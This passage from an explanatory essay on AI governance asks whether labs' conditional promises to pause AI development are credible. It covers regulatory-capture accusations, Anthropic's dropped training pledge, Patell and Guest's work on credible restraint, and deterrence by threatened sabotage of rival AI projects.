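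### Whether anyone should believe the promises

Critics disagree about what a company gains by calling for a pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it uses safety rules to slow its rivals. Anthropic rejects the accusation. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers also saw the company's June essay as a way to stir up interest before its stock market listing.

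Whether a pause would entrench the leaders depends on its terms. If regulators froze every lab at its current level, today's ranking would last as long as the pause did. A common ceiling would instead let followers catch up while the leaders waited. Even then, expensive audits and licences could protect large companies, since small developers have less money to pay for them. Exempting developers whose models are far below the frontier would reduce this problem.

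Other critics doubt that conditional promises commit anyone. Anthropic's promise depends on a verification system that doesn't exist, so for now it doesn't require the company to slow down. The company did commit to researching and helping build such systems, and outsiders can check whether it does. Another reason for doubt is that in February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Kaplan said then that stopping alone while competitors continued "wouldn't actually help anyone". In its new policy, the company promises to be transparent and to try to match competitors' safety work.

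Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why promises of this kind are hard to believe. They study a US promise to other countries not to use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but their reasoning also applies to labs. Making a promise public normally makes it more credible, because breaking it would damage the actor's reputation. But if powerful AI offers a large enough gain, an aggressive actor can pretend to be restrained until it has the advantage, then break its word. An actor that is sincere today may also change its mind, or its leaders may be replaced.

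Patell and Guest therefore also consider actions that would make a promise difficult or impossible to break. For example, a lab might place its chips where other parties could switch them off. This would give its rivals a better reason to trust it than a statement would, but no leading lab is likely to do it first.

These promises don't bind developers who refuse to make them. States could instead try deterrence. Under a strategy called mutual assured AI malfunction, each state would be ready to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival made a bid for dominance. This doesn't require the rival's consent, but it risks starting a war, and it works only against projects that a state can find. A small group running a few servers would be harder to find than a large data centre.
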